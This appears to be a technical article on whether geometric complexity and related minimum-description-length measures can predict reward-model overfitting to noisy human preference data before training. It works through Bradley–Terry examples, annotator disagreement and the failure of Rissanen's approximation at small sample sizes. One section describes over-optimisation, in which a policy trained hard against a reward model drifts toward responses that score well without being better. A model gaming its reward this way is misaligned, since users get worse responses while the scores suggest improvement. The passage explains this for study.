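# Can overfitting of reward models to preference data be predicted before training? Geometric complexity and other measures of flexibility

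## Reward models, noisy preferences and what can be known before training

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to the output of an AI system, usually a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on human judgements about which of two responses is better. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgements are noisy because people disagree with one another, and often with their own answers from a few days before. A reward model with enough adjustable numbers can fit this noise along with the underlying preferences, which is called overfitting.

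Developers usually discover overfitting after training, when they test the model on human judgements they held out. Another approach is to measure how flexible a family of models is. Geometric complexity, a statistical measure of this flexibility, counts the distinguishable probability distributions in the family and can be computed without human judgements. To warn of overfitting in a reward model, it must be computable for the models in use, be relevant to deep neural networks, and track overfitting to preference data in particular.

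### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A comparison is one item of preference data, consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a person preferred. Nathan Lambert gives a typical example in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, where two responses each explain in a sentence why the sky is blue. One names Rayleigh scattering, and the other ends with "it's basically just physics".

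Preference labels depend on the interface used to collect them. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle, an eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used for early Claude models, and plain thumbs-up buttons. Nearly all developers then reduce the answer to a chosen and a rejected response, so weak and strong preferences get the same label. Some collect rankings of several responses and break them into pairs. Four ranked responses yield six comparisons but only three independent score differences, so the number of comparisons overstates how much data there is. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, it kept all the comparisons from one prompt in the same training batch to prevent overfitting.

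To get from labels to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a positive strength p, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Training looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, which amounts to minimising the average over all comparisons of

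loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response's reward is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it is lower by 2, the loss is 2.13. The loss never reaches zero, so if a model can order every training pair correctly, training can always reduce the loss further by widening the gaps between rewards.

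Fitting a noisy label too closely can raise the loss on new people's labels even when the label agrees with the majority. Suppose 70% of people would choose A over B. The best possible prediction is 0.7, and its average loss on new people's labels is 0.61. Now suppose the training set has a single label for this pair, in favour of A, and a flexible model fits it until the predicted probability is 0.99. The training loss on the pair falls to 0.01, but the average loss on new people's labels rises to about 1.39, twice the loss from always predicting 0.5.

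The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the result. For that reason, *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports reward differences for its configurations. Two different parameter settings can therefore describe the same preferences. This redundancy is harmless here but serious in neural networks.

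### Ways of turning parameters into rewards

A reward model's parameterisation is the way its adjustable numbers determine the rewards it gives. The simplest in use is a linear head on frozen features. A language model, whose own weights stay fixed, converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers φ, and the reward is a weighted sum w·φ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) explains that the probability of a preference label then depends only on the dot product of w and the difference between the two responses' feature lists. Fitting w is therefore ordinary logistic regression, with 2,048 weights to fit if there are 2,048 features.

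A small network on the same frozen features can fit curved relations between features and reward. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, use a three-layer network with 256 hidden units on 2,048 features, or just under 0.6 million parameters. The choice of head can affect accuracy. In experiments on a multimodal reward model, *BaseReward* (2025) reports that a single linear layer performed worst and two layers performed best, with no significant gain from adding more.

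Low-rank fine-tuning also changes the language model, but it limits the correction to each selected weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices. The rank is the inner dimension they share. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million entries, while a rank-8 correction to it has 32,768 trainable parameters. Developers train the full reward head alongside these corrections because it is small.

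Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Lambert describes the most common reward model architecture as a language model with a linear head that outputs one number at the end of the response, and adds that developers typically train for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. If a measure could reliably predict overfitting before training, developers could use it to limit overfitting more precisely than this rule of thumb does.

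Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The implicit reward for a response y is β·log(π(y) / π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability the trained model gives to y, π₀(y) is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β is a constant. The full reward also includes a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Sun and van der Schaar give a simplified formula without the reference model, but their main point that DPO also infers a reward from preferences still holds. DPO therefore belongs in the same list, with as many parameters as the language model has.

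### Where the noise comes from

MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. That figure apparently counts a tie against a win as a disagreement, so it overstates how often people pick opposite winners. In a much stricter count, Jha took the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other, and found that the two groups named opposite winners on 9.2% of them. These are the easier items, and Jha treats 9.2% as a floor.

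A good part of the disagreement between annotators comes from taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, excluding those where everyone was nearly indifferent. Such disagreements made up about 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, a similar dataset from NVIDIA. In samples they coded by hand, preferences about the level of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%.

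Whether differences in taste count as noise depends on the model's input. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot. A standard reward model receives only a prompt and a response, so differences in taste between annotators act as random variation in the labels. A model that also received the annotator's identity could predict some of these differences.

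People are also inconsistent with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked as strong preferences and 58.6% of those they had marked as slight. With 75 comparisons, the overall rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, but even at the top of that range, about one label in five would change.

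Carelessness adds to this. The same experimenters discarded 151 of their 972 original judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that inattention is only part of the problem, because people also answer questions on which they have no opinion or construct a preference on the spot. In a dataset of harm ratings, dropping the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They found that the inconsistency was biased in a particular direction, so collecting more labels does not average it away, and held-out labels from the same annotators share the bias.

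Pooling creates a different difficulty, because the majority's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because a scalar reward forces the pooled comparisons into a transitive ranking (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). A Bradley–Terry model does best by giving all three responses the same reward, for a loss of 0.69 per comparison, whereas 0.64 would be attainable without requiring a transitive ranking. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if there is no such cycle. They also prove that with three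 or more labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The second theorem assumes that people draw their rankings at random from a particular family of distributions, so it does not establish how common cycles are in real data.

Unlike the other kinds of noise, cycles are no easier for a more flexible reward model to fit. But they appear in the training data only when the same responses recur across comparisons. If each response occurs in a single pair, the training set contains no cycles, and a flexible enough model can fit every label, even if the population's preferences are cyclic.

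### Overfitting, over-optimisation and new distributions

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training comparisons and on unseen ones from the same source. We can measure this gap in accuracy or in loss, and one can change without the other. In the 70% example above, the overconfident model still picks the more popular response, so its accuracy does not fall even though its loss doubles.

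"The same source" also needs care. If one person's judgements appear in both the training and test data, the test does not show how the model performs on new people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) both split their data by participant for this reason. The latter compares a reward model's performance on the same pairs when they are in its training data and when they are held out.

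A more flexible reward model can have a larger gap between training and test performance than a rigid one and still predict unseen labels better, because it also fits people's real preferences better. Measures of flexibility can help estimate this gap, but they don't measure how well a family of models can match what people want. A developer choosing between models needs to know both.

Over-optimisation is a separate failure from overfitting, though it is often called overfitting too. When developers train a language model (in this role called the policy) hard against a reward model, the policy can drift towards responses that score well without being better. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* that in overfitting, training and held-out performance measure the same task on different data. An over-optimised policy does improve on the reward model's scores, but those scores diverge from what users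 want.

The standard demonstration, which Lambert recounts, is a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the comparisons instead. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised policies against them. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the score from the 6-billion-parameter model rose and then fell. The fall started later and was more gradual for larger reward models, which is the opposite of what we would expect in this experiment if we measured flexibility by counting parameters.

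The two failures are connected. Lambert reports that John Schulman, then at OpenAI, divided the errors into approximation error (the reward model cannot represent the preferences), estimation error (it overfits its training set) and optimisation error (the policy is trained too hard against it). A measure of overfitting concerns only estimation error. Anthropic isolated something close to estimation error by splitting its comparisons in half, training a separate 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, and optimising a policy against one model while scoring it with both. When the two scores diverge, the policy is exploiting quirks of one half of the data. This method does not detect mistakes that both models share.

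A reward model can also fail because the data change. The prompts, response styles or judges may differ from those behind its training comparisons. Jha's figures illustrate the effect of changing judges. A model that matched the unanimous crowd labels perfectly, with no generalisation gap, would still be wrong about which response is better on 9.2% of those items if the experts' labels were the standard.

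### What a prediction could use, and what it has to beat

Measures of flexibility differ in the information they require. A label-free measure uses the model family and the compared items, but neither the preference labels nor any training. The parameter count is the crudest example, and the Fisher volume, the main ingredient of geometric complexity, is another. A training-free measure may use the labels but needs no trained weights. An example is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a model with randomly drawn parameters produces the observed labels. A post-fit measure requires the trained model, so it is useful for diagnosis but comes too late to help decide what to train.

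A measure that doesn't use labels can't detect noise in them. MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers judged the same items, so for any given reward model, such a measure takes the same value on both sets of labels, however noisy either may be. It would take that value even if every label were random. The measure can estimate how much noise a model could fit, but the amount of noise in the labels has to be estimated separately, for instance by asking people the same question twice.

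The attraction is that the answer would come early. A developer has to settle on a head, a rank for low-rank fine-tuning, and a number of comparisons to buy. The usual method is a sweep: train every candidate and compare. For small models this costs almost nothing. Sun and colleagues trained their three-layer network on 10,000 comparisons in 28 seconds on an ordinary processor. A rank-8 fine-tune of a 2-billion-parameter model took 4,755 seconds on a V100, by now an old graphics chip. A sweep of sixty runs would take 28 minutes in the one case and about 79 hours in the other. Their experiments also suggest that the choice matters, since the small network matched or beat the fine-tuned language models when labels were few or very noisy, and lost to the 2-billion-parameter one on helpfulness data as labels improved in number and quality. (The annotators in those experiments were simulated.)

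A measure that needs no labels is perhaps more useful for planning the data budget. Lambert puts a typical contract for human preference data at around $500,000. Prompts and responses exist before anyone labels them, so a developer could compute the measure before signing a contract.

Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons is a strong alternative to these methods because it measures overfitting directly, while they infer it. The procedure is the same for a linear head and a fully fine-tuned network, and the result already includes the effects of label noise, the training algorithm and the number of passes through the data. The standard error is also easy to calculate, and is about 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 held-out comparisons and an accuracy near 70%.

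When a reward model is small, cross-validation leaves little need for a measure of flexibility that predicts overfitting before training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fits a logistic regression on about a dozen features to only 291 clear preferences. It chooses the strength of the penalty on large weights by cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the held-out set. This requires about a thousand fits, but each takes very little computation. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of the preferences of people outside its training data.

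Testing on a held-out set requires labels that already exist, some of which must be withheld from training, and a training run for every candidate. A developer who picks the best of many candidates on the same held-out comparisons will also start to overfit those comparisons. A measure computed before training is therefore most useful when training runs are expensive or labels have not yet been bought, which is mostly the case for large neural reward models.

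## Geometric complexity: counting the distributions a model can produce

Two models with the same number of parameters can differ widely in how much noise they can fit. *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition* (Myung, Pitt and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of y = θx and y = x^θ, which each have one parameter, θ. The first equation produces only straight lines through the origin. For x between 0 and 1, the second produces an almost flat line near 1 when θ is small, a diagonal when θ is 1, and, when θ is large, a curve that stays near 0 and then rises steeply.

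Heck, Moshagen and Erdfelder (2014) note in *Model selection by minimum description length* that, in psychology, Stevens's power law is more complex than Fechner's logarithmic law, although the two have the same number of parameters. Both laws relate the strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels. Reward models of equal size could also differ in complexity. A linear head on 32,768 features has as many trainable parameters as a rank-8 correction to a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix, but the two may not be able to fit the same amount of noise.

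### Fitting every possible data set

Geometric complexity comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. MDL ranks models by how much they help compress the data. Any probability distribution p corresponds to a code that describes a data set x in −ln p(x) nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so probable data get short descriptions. For preference labels, this code length is the Bradley–Terry training loss summed over the comparisons instead of averaged.

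A parameterisation gives a family of distributions, one for each setting θ of the parameters. For a data set x, let θ̂(x) be the setting that makes x most probable, and let f(x | θ̂(x)) be the probability of x under that setting. The shortest description of x available within the family then has length −ln f(x | θ̂(x)). This description cannot serve as a code, because a sender and a receiver have to agree on their code before they see the data, and θ̂(x) depends on the data. For the same reason, if the family has more than one member, the best-fit probabilities of all possible data sets add up to more than 1, so they are not a probability distribution.

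Dividing by their sum turns them into one:

p*(x) = f(x | θ̂(x)) / C, where C = Σ f(y | θ̂(y)), summed over all possible data sets y.

This is the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) distribution. Its code length is −ln f(x | θ̂(x)) + ln C. The first term measures how badly the family fits the data, and the second, ln C, is the family's parametric complexity.

Regret is the extra code length compared with the best code in hindsight. The regret of NML is ln C for every data set. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) gives a short proof that no other distribution has a smaller worst-case regret. Probabilities must sum to 1, so any other distribution gives at least one data set a lower probability than NML does, and its regret on that data set is higher than ln C.

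C is large when the family can fit many different data sets well. A family with a single distribution has C = 1 and a complexity of zero. Because n preference labels can come out in 2ⁿ ways and no probability exceeds 1, ln C is at most n ln 2. Only a family that can fit every labelling perfectly reaches this bound.

C can also be read as the number of distributions that one could tell apart with a given amount of data. For a family with a finite number M of distributions, Grünwald shows that C equals M minus the summed probabilities of mistaking one member for another. Suppose a family has two members, one in which 30% of people prefer response A and one in which 70% do. C is then 1.4 with one comparison, 1.80 with ten, and almost exactly 2 with a hundred.

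### One pair of responses, compared n times

The smallest possible reward model covers a single pair of responses, A and B. Its one parameter is the reward difference d, and the probability that a person prefers A is p = σ(d). Suppose n people compare the pair. If y of them choose A, the best-fitting probability is y/n, and C is the sum over all y from 0 to n of

(n choose y) · (y/n)^y · (1 − y/n)^(n−y).

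With one comparison, the model can fit either label perfectly, so C is 2 and the complexity is ln 2 = 0.69, the highest possible value for one label. For n = 10, Myung, Navarro and Pitt (2006), in *Model Selection by Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, calculate C as 4.66, which makes the complexity 1.54 nats. *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (2022) gives the same result as 2.22 bits. The two unanimous outcomes each add 1 to the sum, while a 5–5 split adds only 0.25, the highest probability the model can give an exact tie.

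MDL adds this number to the code length of the data and selects the model with the smallest total. Suppose 7 of the 10 people chose A. The best-fitting probability is 0.7, which gives the ten labels a code length of 6.11 nats, and adding the complexity brings the total to 7.65. A model that treats every judgement as a fair coin flip has no adjustable parameter, so its complexity is zero and its total is just its code length, 10 ln 2, or 6.93. MDL therefore selects the coin-flip model, because seven out of ten is too weak a sign of a real preference. With eight out of ten, the adjustable model's total falls to 6.54, and MDL selects it instead.

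### Rissanen's approximation

Adding up the best fits is easy when there are eleven possible counts. It is hopeless for most reward models, since 10,000 comparisons have 2^10,000 possible labellings. In 1996 Rissanen derived an approximation for large samples:

ln C ≈ (k/2) ln(n/2π) + ln ∫ √det I(θ) dθ.

Myung and colleagues called the right-hand side geometric complexity. Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations, and I(θ) is the Fisher information matrix for one observation, which measures how strongly the predicted distribution changes when each parameter changes slightly. The determinant combines these sensitivities into one number, and integrating its square root over all allowed parameter settings gives the Fisher volume.

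The first term grows with the amount of data, because finer differences between distributions are detectable in larger samples. Doubling n adds only 0.35 nats per parameter, while doubling the number of parameters doubles the term. The second term depends on the form of the equation and the range of values the parameters can take, but not on n. Neither term requires labels, because the Fisher information is an average over the labels that the model itself predicts.

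For the single pair, the Fisher information about the reward difference d is p(1 − p). It is highest, at 0.25, when people are evenly divided, and falls to 0.01 at p = 0.99, because raising an already large reward difference hardly changes the prediction. The integral of √(p(1 − p)) over all d is exactly π. It is finite because large differences contribute so little, with those beyond 10 in either direction making up less than 1% of the total. The approximation for the pair is therefore ½ ln(n/2π) + ln π.

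| Comparisons of the pair (n) | C | Exact complexity, ln C | Rissanen's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 4.66 | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 13.21 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

The approximation is good at 100 comparisons, but with one comparison it gives only a third of the true value. It may therefore be inaccurate for preference data, where a typical pair of responses gets one label, or a few at most.

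### Why the volume counts distributions

Balasubramanian explained how the Fisher volume relates to counting distributions in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics on the Space of Probability Distributions* (1997). Suppose we draw n observations from one of two parameter settings and try to guess which setting produced them. If we cap the probability of one kind of mistake, the lowest achievable probability of the other kind shrinks roughly as exp(−nD), where D is the relative entropy between the two distributions, a measure of how different they are. Two settings are therefore hard to tell apart when D is smaller than some tolerance divided by n.

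For nearby settings, D ≈ ½ Δθᵀ I(θ) Δθ, where Δθ is the difference between their parameters. The settings that are hard to tell apart from θ therefore fill a small ellipsoid around it. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to n^(−k/2) / √det I(θ), so it is smaller where the Fisher information is high and shrinks as data accumulate. The number of ellipsoids needed to cover the whole parameter space is proportional to n^(k/2) times the Fisher volume, and the logarithm of that number has the same two parts as Rissanen's formula. The two formulas match exactly if each ellipsoid has a Fisher volume of (2π/n)^(k/2).

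We can show the spacing in the single-pair example by writing p as sin²(φ/2), where the angle φ runs from 0 to π. The Fisher information about φ is 1 everywhere, so equal distances along a line of length π represent equal differences between distributions. With ten comparisons, each cell on the line is √(2π/10) ≈ 0.79 wide, so about four fit, compared with about forty for a thousand comparisons.

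On the reward scale, the cells get wider as the reward difference grows. With a thousand comparisons, a cell is 0.16 wide around a reward difference of zero and 0.80 wide around a difference of 4.6, where 99% of people prefer the same response. A reward model that increases an already large difference therefore produces few new distinguishable distributions.

A count of distributions should not depend on how the parameters are written. Balasubramanian's *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor For Inference of Parametric Distributions* illustrates this with a two-parameter family, which one person can describe with coordinates x and y and another with a distance and an angle. If each measures volume directly in their own parameters, they get different answers for the same family. The Fisher volume stays the same because when a new parameterisation stretches a region, the square root of the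 determinant of the Fisher information matrix falls there by the same factor. For the single pair, p has a range of length 1, φ a range of length π, and d an infinite range, but the Fisher volume is π in all three cases.

The value depends on the plan for collecting the data. Myung, Navarro and Pitt give the example of seven heads in ten coin tosses. The experimenter may have planned to toss the coin ten times, or to continue until the seventh head. The two plans allow different sets of possible data sets, even though the observed data are the same. Under the first plan, the complexity is 1.54 nats. Under the second, the number of tosses has no upper limit, and the sum is infinite. Some statisticians regard this dependence as a flaw, because they hold that the stopping rule should not affect what one concludes from data. Buyers of preference labels usually order a fixed number, so this ambiguity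 rarely arises for them. But the plan also includes the choice of which responses to compare, and that choice changes a reward model's Fisher volume.

Counting distributions also connects the measure to Bayesian statistics. Balasubramanian shows that giving every distinguishable distribution the same prior probability leads to Jeffreys' prior, whose density is proportional to √det I(θ). Under this prior, the negative log marginal likelihood approaches the best fit plus geometric complexity as n grows. Balasubramanian's expansion also contains a robustness term, which favours families with many distributions close to the truth. This term depends on the data and disappears in large samples when the truth belongs to the family.

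### Comparison with AIC and BIC

Two more common criteria penalise only the number of parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is −2 ln f(x | θ̂(x)) + 2k, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is −2 ln f(x | θ̂(x)) + k ln n. Each selects the model with the lowest value. Halving them puts them on the same scale as MDL, with penalties of k and (k/2) ln n. The halved BIC penalty is geometric complexity without the parts that stay constant as n grows, including the Fisher volume.

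Leaving out the volume does no harm when data are plentiful. For well-behaved models in large samples, the generalisation gap in loss averages about k/n. AIC is based on this estimate, which does not include the Fisher volume. Myung, Navarro and Pitt describe a related result for the total loss when each observation is predicted from the ones before it. Under certain conditions, this total approaches the loss of the best fit plus (k/2) ln n, apart from terms that stop growing as n increases. The volume is part of those terms, so it affects the total loss but barely affects the loss on the next observation once there are many.

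So if the Fisher volume can predict the generalisation gap better than a parameter count does, it should do so when data are scarce relative to the number of parameters. Most reward models are in that situation, but Rissanen's approximation is least reliable there.

### Tests on models of perception and categorisation

Myung and colleagues tested whether the extra term helps in choosing between models. They generated artificial data from each of two models, fitted both models to every data set, and recorded how often each criterion picked the model that produced the data.

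The first pair of models describes how people combine two sources of information, such as sight and sound, when they sort a stimulus into one of two categories. One source supports category A with strength θ and the other with strength λ, both between 0 and 1. In the Linear Integration Model (LIM), the probability of answering A is the average, (θ + λ)/2. In the Fuzzy Logical Model of Perception (FLMP), the probability is θλ / (θλ + (1 − θ)(1 − λ)). If both strengths are 0.9, LIM predicts 0.9 and FLMP predicts 0.99.

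FLMP and LIM have the same number of parameters, but FLMP's geometric complexity is 8.74 higher, which means it can produce about 6,200 distinguishable distributions for each one that LIM can produce. This is probably partly because one extreme source is enough to push FLMP's prediction close to 0 or 1, where small changes in probability are easiest to detect, while LIM's prediction gets there only if both sources are extreme.

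FLMP is also the one that resembles a reward model, because both add terms on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). In FLMP, the log-odds of answering A are the log-odds of θ plus those of λ. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to B are r(A) − r(B).

The second pair concerns how people learn categories. In the generalised context model (GCM), people compare a new item with the stored members of each category. In the prototype model (PRT), they compare it with one typical member per category. These models also have the same number of parameters, but their geometric complexity differs by only 0.60, or a factor of 1.8.

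| Model that produced the data | Sample size (N) | Correct choices with AIC or BIC | Correct choices with MDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLMP | 20 | 100% | 89% |
| LIM | 20 | 49% | 100% |
| FLMP | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| LIM | 150 | 83% | 100% |
| GCM | 20 | 98% | 96% |
| PRT | 20 | 85% | 93% |
| GCM | 150 | 99% | 99% |
| PRT | 150 | 99% | 99% |

When two models have the same number of parameters, the AIC and BIC penalties cancel, so both criteria select the model that fits better. At N = 20, they selected FLMP for about half of the data sets that LIM had produced, because FLMP was flexible enough to fit LIM's noise better than LIM did. Under MDL, FLMP's log-likelihood must exceed LIM's by more than 8.74 for FLMP to be selected. This requirement eliminated the errors on LIM's data but led to an 11% error rate on FLMP's data in the small samples. Averaged over the two sources, MDL selected the correct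 model 94.5% of the time at N = 20, compared with 74.5% for AIC and BIC.

For the categorisation models, the corresponding averages were 94.5% and 91.5%, and with 150 observations there was no difference. Geometric complexity is thus most useful when two families differ a lot in volume and the sample is small. However, the simulations were a favourable test because one of the two candidates had always produced the data, and success meant identifying that candidate rather than predicting the generalisation gap.

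Myung, Navarro and Pitt applied exact parametric complexity to data from people. Psychologists had measured how quickly participants learned six kinds of category, and Myung, Navarro and Pitt asked how many of the six learning curves really differ. A single curve for all six kinds had a complexity of 70 nats but fitted badly, giving a total code length of 16,408. Six separate curves fitted best, but their complexity was 343 and the total was 14,861. The shortest code, at 14,834, came from merging the third, fourth and fifth kinds and keeping the others separate. This agrees with the consensus among researchers in the field, who had grouped the curves by eye. The sum that defines the complexity was manageable because the family consists of independent parts, whose complexities add up.

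Myung and colleagues ended their 2000 paper by saying they would extend the approach to connectionist networks, an older term for neural networks. Whether this can work depends on the conditions behind Rissanen's approximation.

### Conditions on the approximation

The Fisher volume has to be finite. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) points out that even the exact sum or integral is infinite for nearly every family whose outcomes have no upper or lower limit, including the normal distribution with an unknown mean. The modern remedy is to weight the parameter settings with a "luckiness function". *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (2024) explains that restricting the parameters to a limited range is a special case of this. The result then depends on the chosen range. For preference labels, the exact complexity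 is always finite because it cannot exceed n ln 2 for n binary labels, but Rissanen's approximation has no such limit.

The Fisher information also has to be invertible. Suppose we describe the single pair with two parameters, the rewards r(A) and r(B), instead of their difference. The preference probability depends only on the difference, so the determinant of the Fisher information is zero at every parameter setting. The Fisher volume is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, even though the family contains the same distributions. Fixing r(B) at zero makes the Fisher information invertible again. Neural networks have redundancies that are much harder to remove.

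The approximation also requires the best-fitting parameters to stay away from the edge of their range. If all ten people choose A, the best-fitting reward difference is infinite. With a single label per pair, it is always infinite, which helps explain why the approximation is so poor at n = 1.

Finally, there must be enough data. Grünwald, citing Foster and Stine, reports that the approximation is in general valid only if k is much smaller than n. A linear head with 2,048 weights and 10,000 comparisons has about five comparisons per weight, which may not be enough. The small three-layer network from the previous section, trained on the same number of comparisons, has about sixty weights per comparison.

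### Ranking errors in small samples

*A Note on the Applied Use of MDL Approximations* (Navarro, 2004) shows, using two models of forgetting, that too little data can do worse than make the estimate imprecise. In the exponential model, the probability of remembering a word after time t is a·exp(−bt). The second model, a·exp(−bt^w), adds a parameter w between 0 and 1. It includes the exponential model as the case w = 1, so it must be more flexible, and its exact parametric complexity is higher for every sample size.

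The approximation ranks the complexity of the two models in the wrong order. In a typical experiment with eight time points, the Fisher volume is 8.08 for the exponential model and 0.44 for the larger one. The larger model's additional parameter increases its first term, but this outweighs its smaller volume only from 2,096 observations. None of the 77 data sets in a related study by Navarro and colleagues was that large. For all of them, the larger model would have fitted at least as well and received a smaller penalty, so it would have been selected regardless of the data.

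Navarro explains the error geometrically. Rissanen's formula compares the volume of the family with the volume of a small ellipsoid around the best fit, and assumes that the ellipsoid lies inside the family. The parameter w extends the family so little that the ellipsoid sticks out on both sides, "like a marble embedded in a sheet of paper". Navarro recommends checking that the ellipsoid's volume, (2π/n)^(k/2), is smaller than the Fisher volume, which amounts to checking that the estimated complexity is positive. Navarro acknowledges that this is a weak safeguard. The larger forgetting model passes the check from 11 observations, but the ranking becomes correct only after almost 2,100 more.

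Heck and colleagues turned the crossing point into a better test. For two families with k₁ and k₂ parameters and Fisher volumes V₁ and V₂, the two estimates are equal at

N′ = 2π · (V₂ / V₁)^(2 / (k₁ − k₂)).

At sample sizes below N′, the approximation ranks the families wrongly if their exact complexities keep the same order at all sample sizes, which is always true when one family contains the other. In three applications from psychology, N′ ranged from 80 to 8,616, depending on the models and on the mix of items in the experiment. Several published experiments had fewer observations than N′. In a study of how people remember who said what, three experiments had 1,920 observations each, while N′ was at least 2,568 for every mix of items that Heck and colleagues tabulated.

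A sample larger than N′ guarantees only that the approximation ranks the models correctly by complexity. In one of the three applications, N′ was 80, but at 150 observations the approximation was still far below the exact complexity of one model. FLMP and LIM have the same number of parameters, so their approximate complexities don't cross as the sample grows, and their order can't reverse.

Under the formula, an additional parameter that multiplies the Fisher volume by a factor c raises the estimated complexity only when n is larger than 2π/c². In Navarro's example c is about 0.055, which gives the 2,096 observations. Suppose a developer extends a reward model's linear head from 1,024 to 2,048 features, and each new weight multiplies the volume by 0.01 on average. The larger head can fit everything the smaller one can and more, but with fewer than about 63,000 comparisons its geometric complexity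 would be lower. A developer who relied on this measure would expect the more flexible model to overfit less.

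## Computing geometric complexity for a linear reward model

A linear head on frozen features is simple enough that we can determine its parametric complexity to within a few nats, even for tens of thousands of comparisons. We can therefore check Rissanen's approximation against the true value at realistic sizes, where the approximation is probably far too low.

### Logistic regression on feature differences

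The first section described fitting a linear head as logistic regression on the difference z between two responses' lists of features φ. With w as the list of weights,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w·z), where z = φ(A) − φ(B).

The regression has no intercept, the constant that ordinary logistic regression adds to w·z. An intercept would mean that people favour whichever response comes first, regardless of content. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian et al., 2025) uses this form to analyse RLHF mathematically. Its features come from a language model without its last layer, and w replaces that layer's weights.

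Let y be 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. For a single comparison, Li and colleagues give the first and second derivatives of the training loss as

first derivative = (σ(w·z) − y) z

second derivative = σ(w·z) (1 − σ(w·z)) z zᵀ.

The label y appears only in the first. The Fisher information is the average of the second derivative over the labels that the model predicts, and this average is trivial because the second derivative is the same for both labels. For n comparisons together, the Fisher information is

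I(w) = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ) zᵢ zᵢᵀ, where pᵢ = σ(w·zᵢ).

A developer can compute the matrix without labels, but needs the responses first because the matrix depends on the differences zᵢ.

Any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels. If a feature is the length of the prompt, it has the same value for both responses, so its difference is always zero and its weight has no effect on the predictions. The Fisher information then has no inverse and the Fisher volume is zero, as in the earlier example of a single pair with two rewards. Counting only the directions in which the differences vary solves this problem. The number of these directions, q, is the rank of the matrix Z, which has one row for each comparison.

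The rank q can be much lower than the number of features. With four responses to one prompt, only three differences are independent, so q is at most 3 no matter how many features there are. In general, m responses spread over k prompts give a rank of at most m − k.

*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) reports that the 6-billion-parameter reward model behind InstructGPT had 4,096 units in its last layer. If a developer froze everything below that layer and trained only a linear head, q would be 4,096, provided the differences vary in every direction. The examples below use this realistic head size with 60,000 comparisons.

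### A surface inside a cube

Dowty (2014), in *Volumes of logistic regression models with applications to model selection*, proved that the Fisher volume of such a model is always finite, and that

π^q ≤ Fisher volume ≤ (n choose q) · π^q.

Dowty calculates the volume from the Fisher information of all n comparisons together, so the volume already accounts for the sample size. Rissanen's approximation then becomes ln C ≈ ln(volume) − (q/2) ln 2π.

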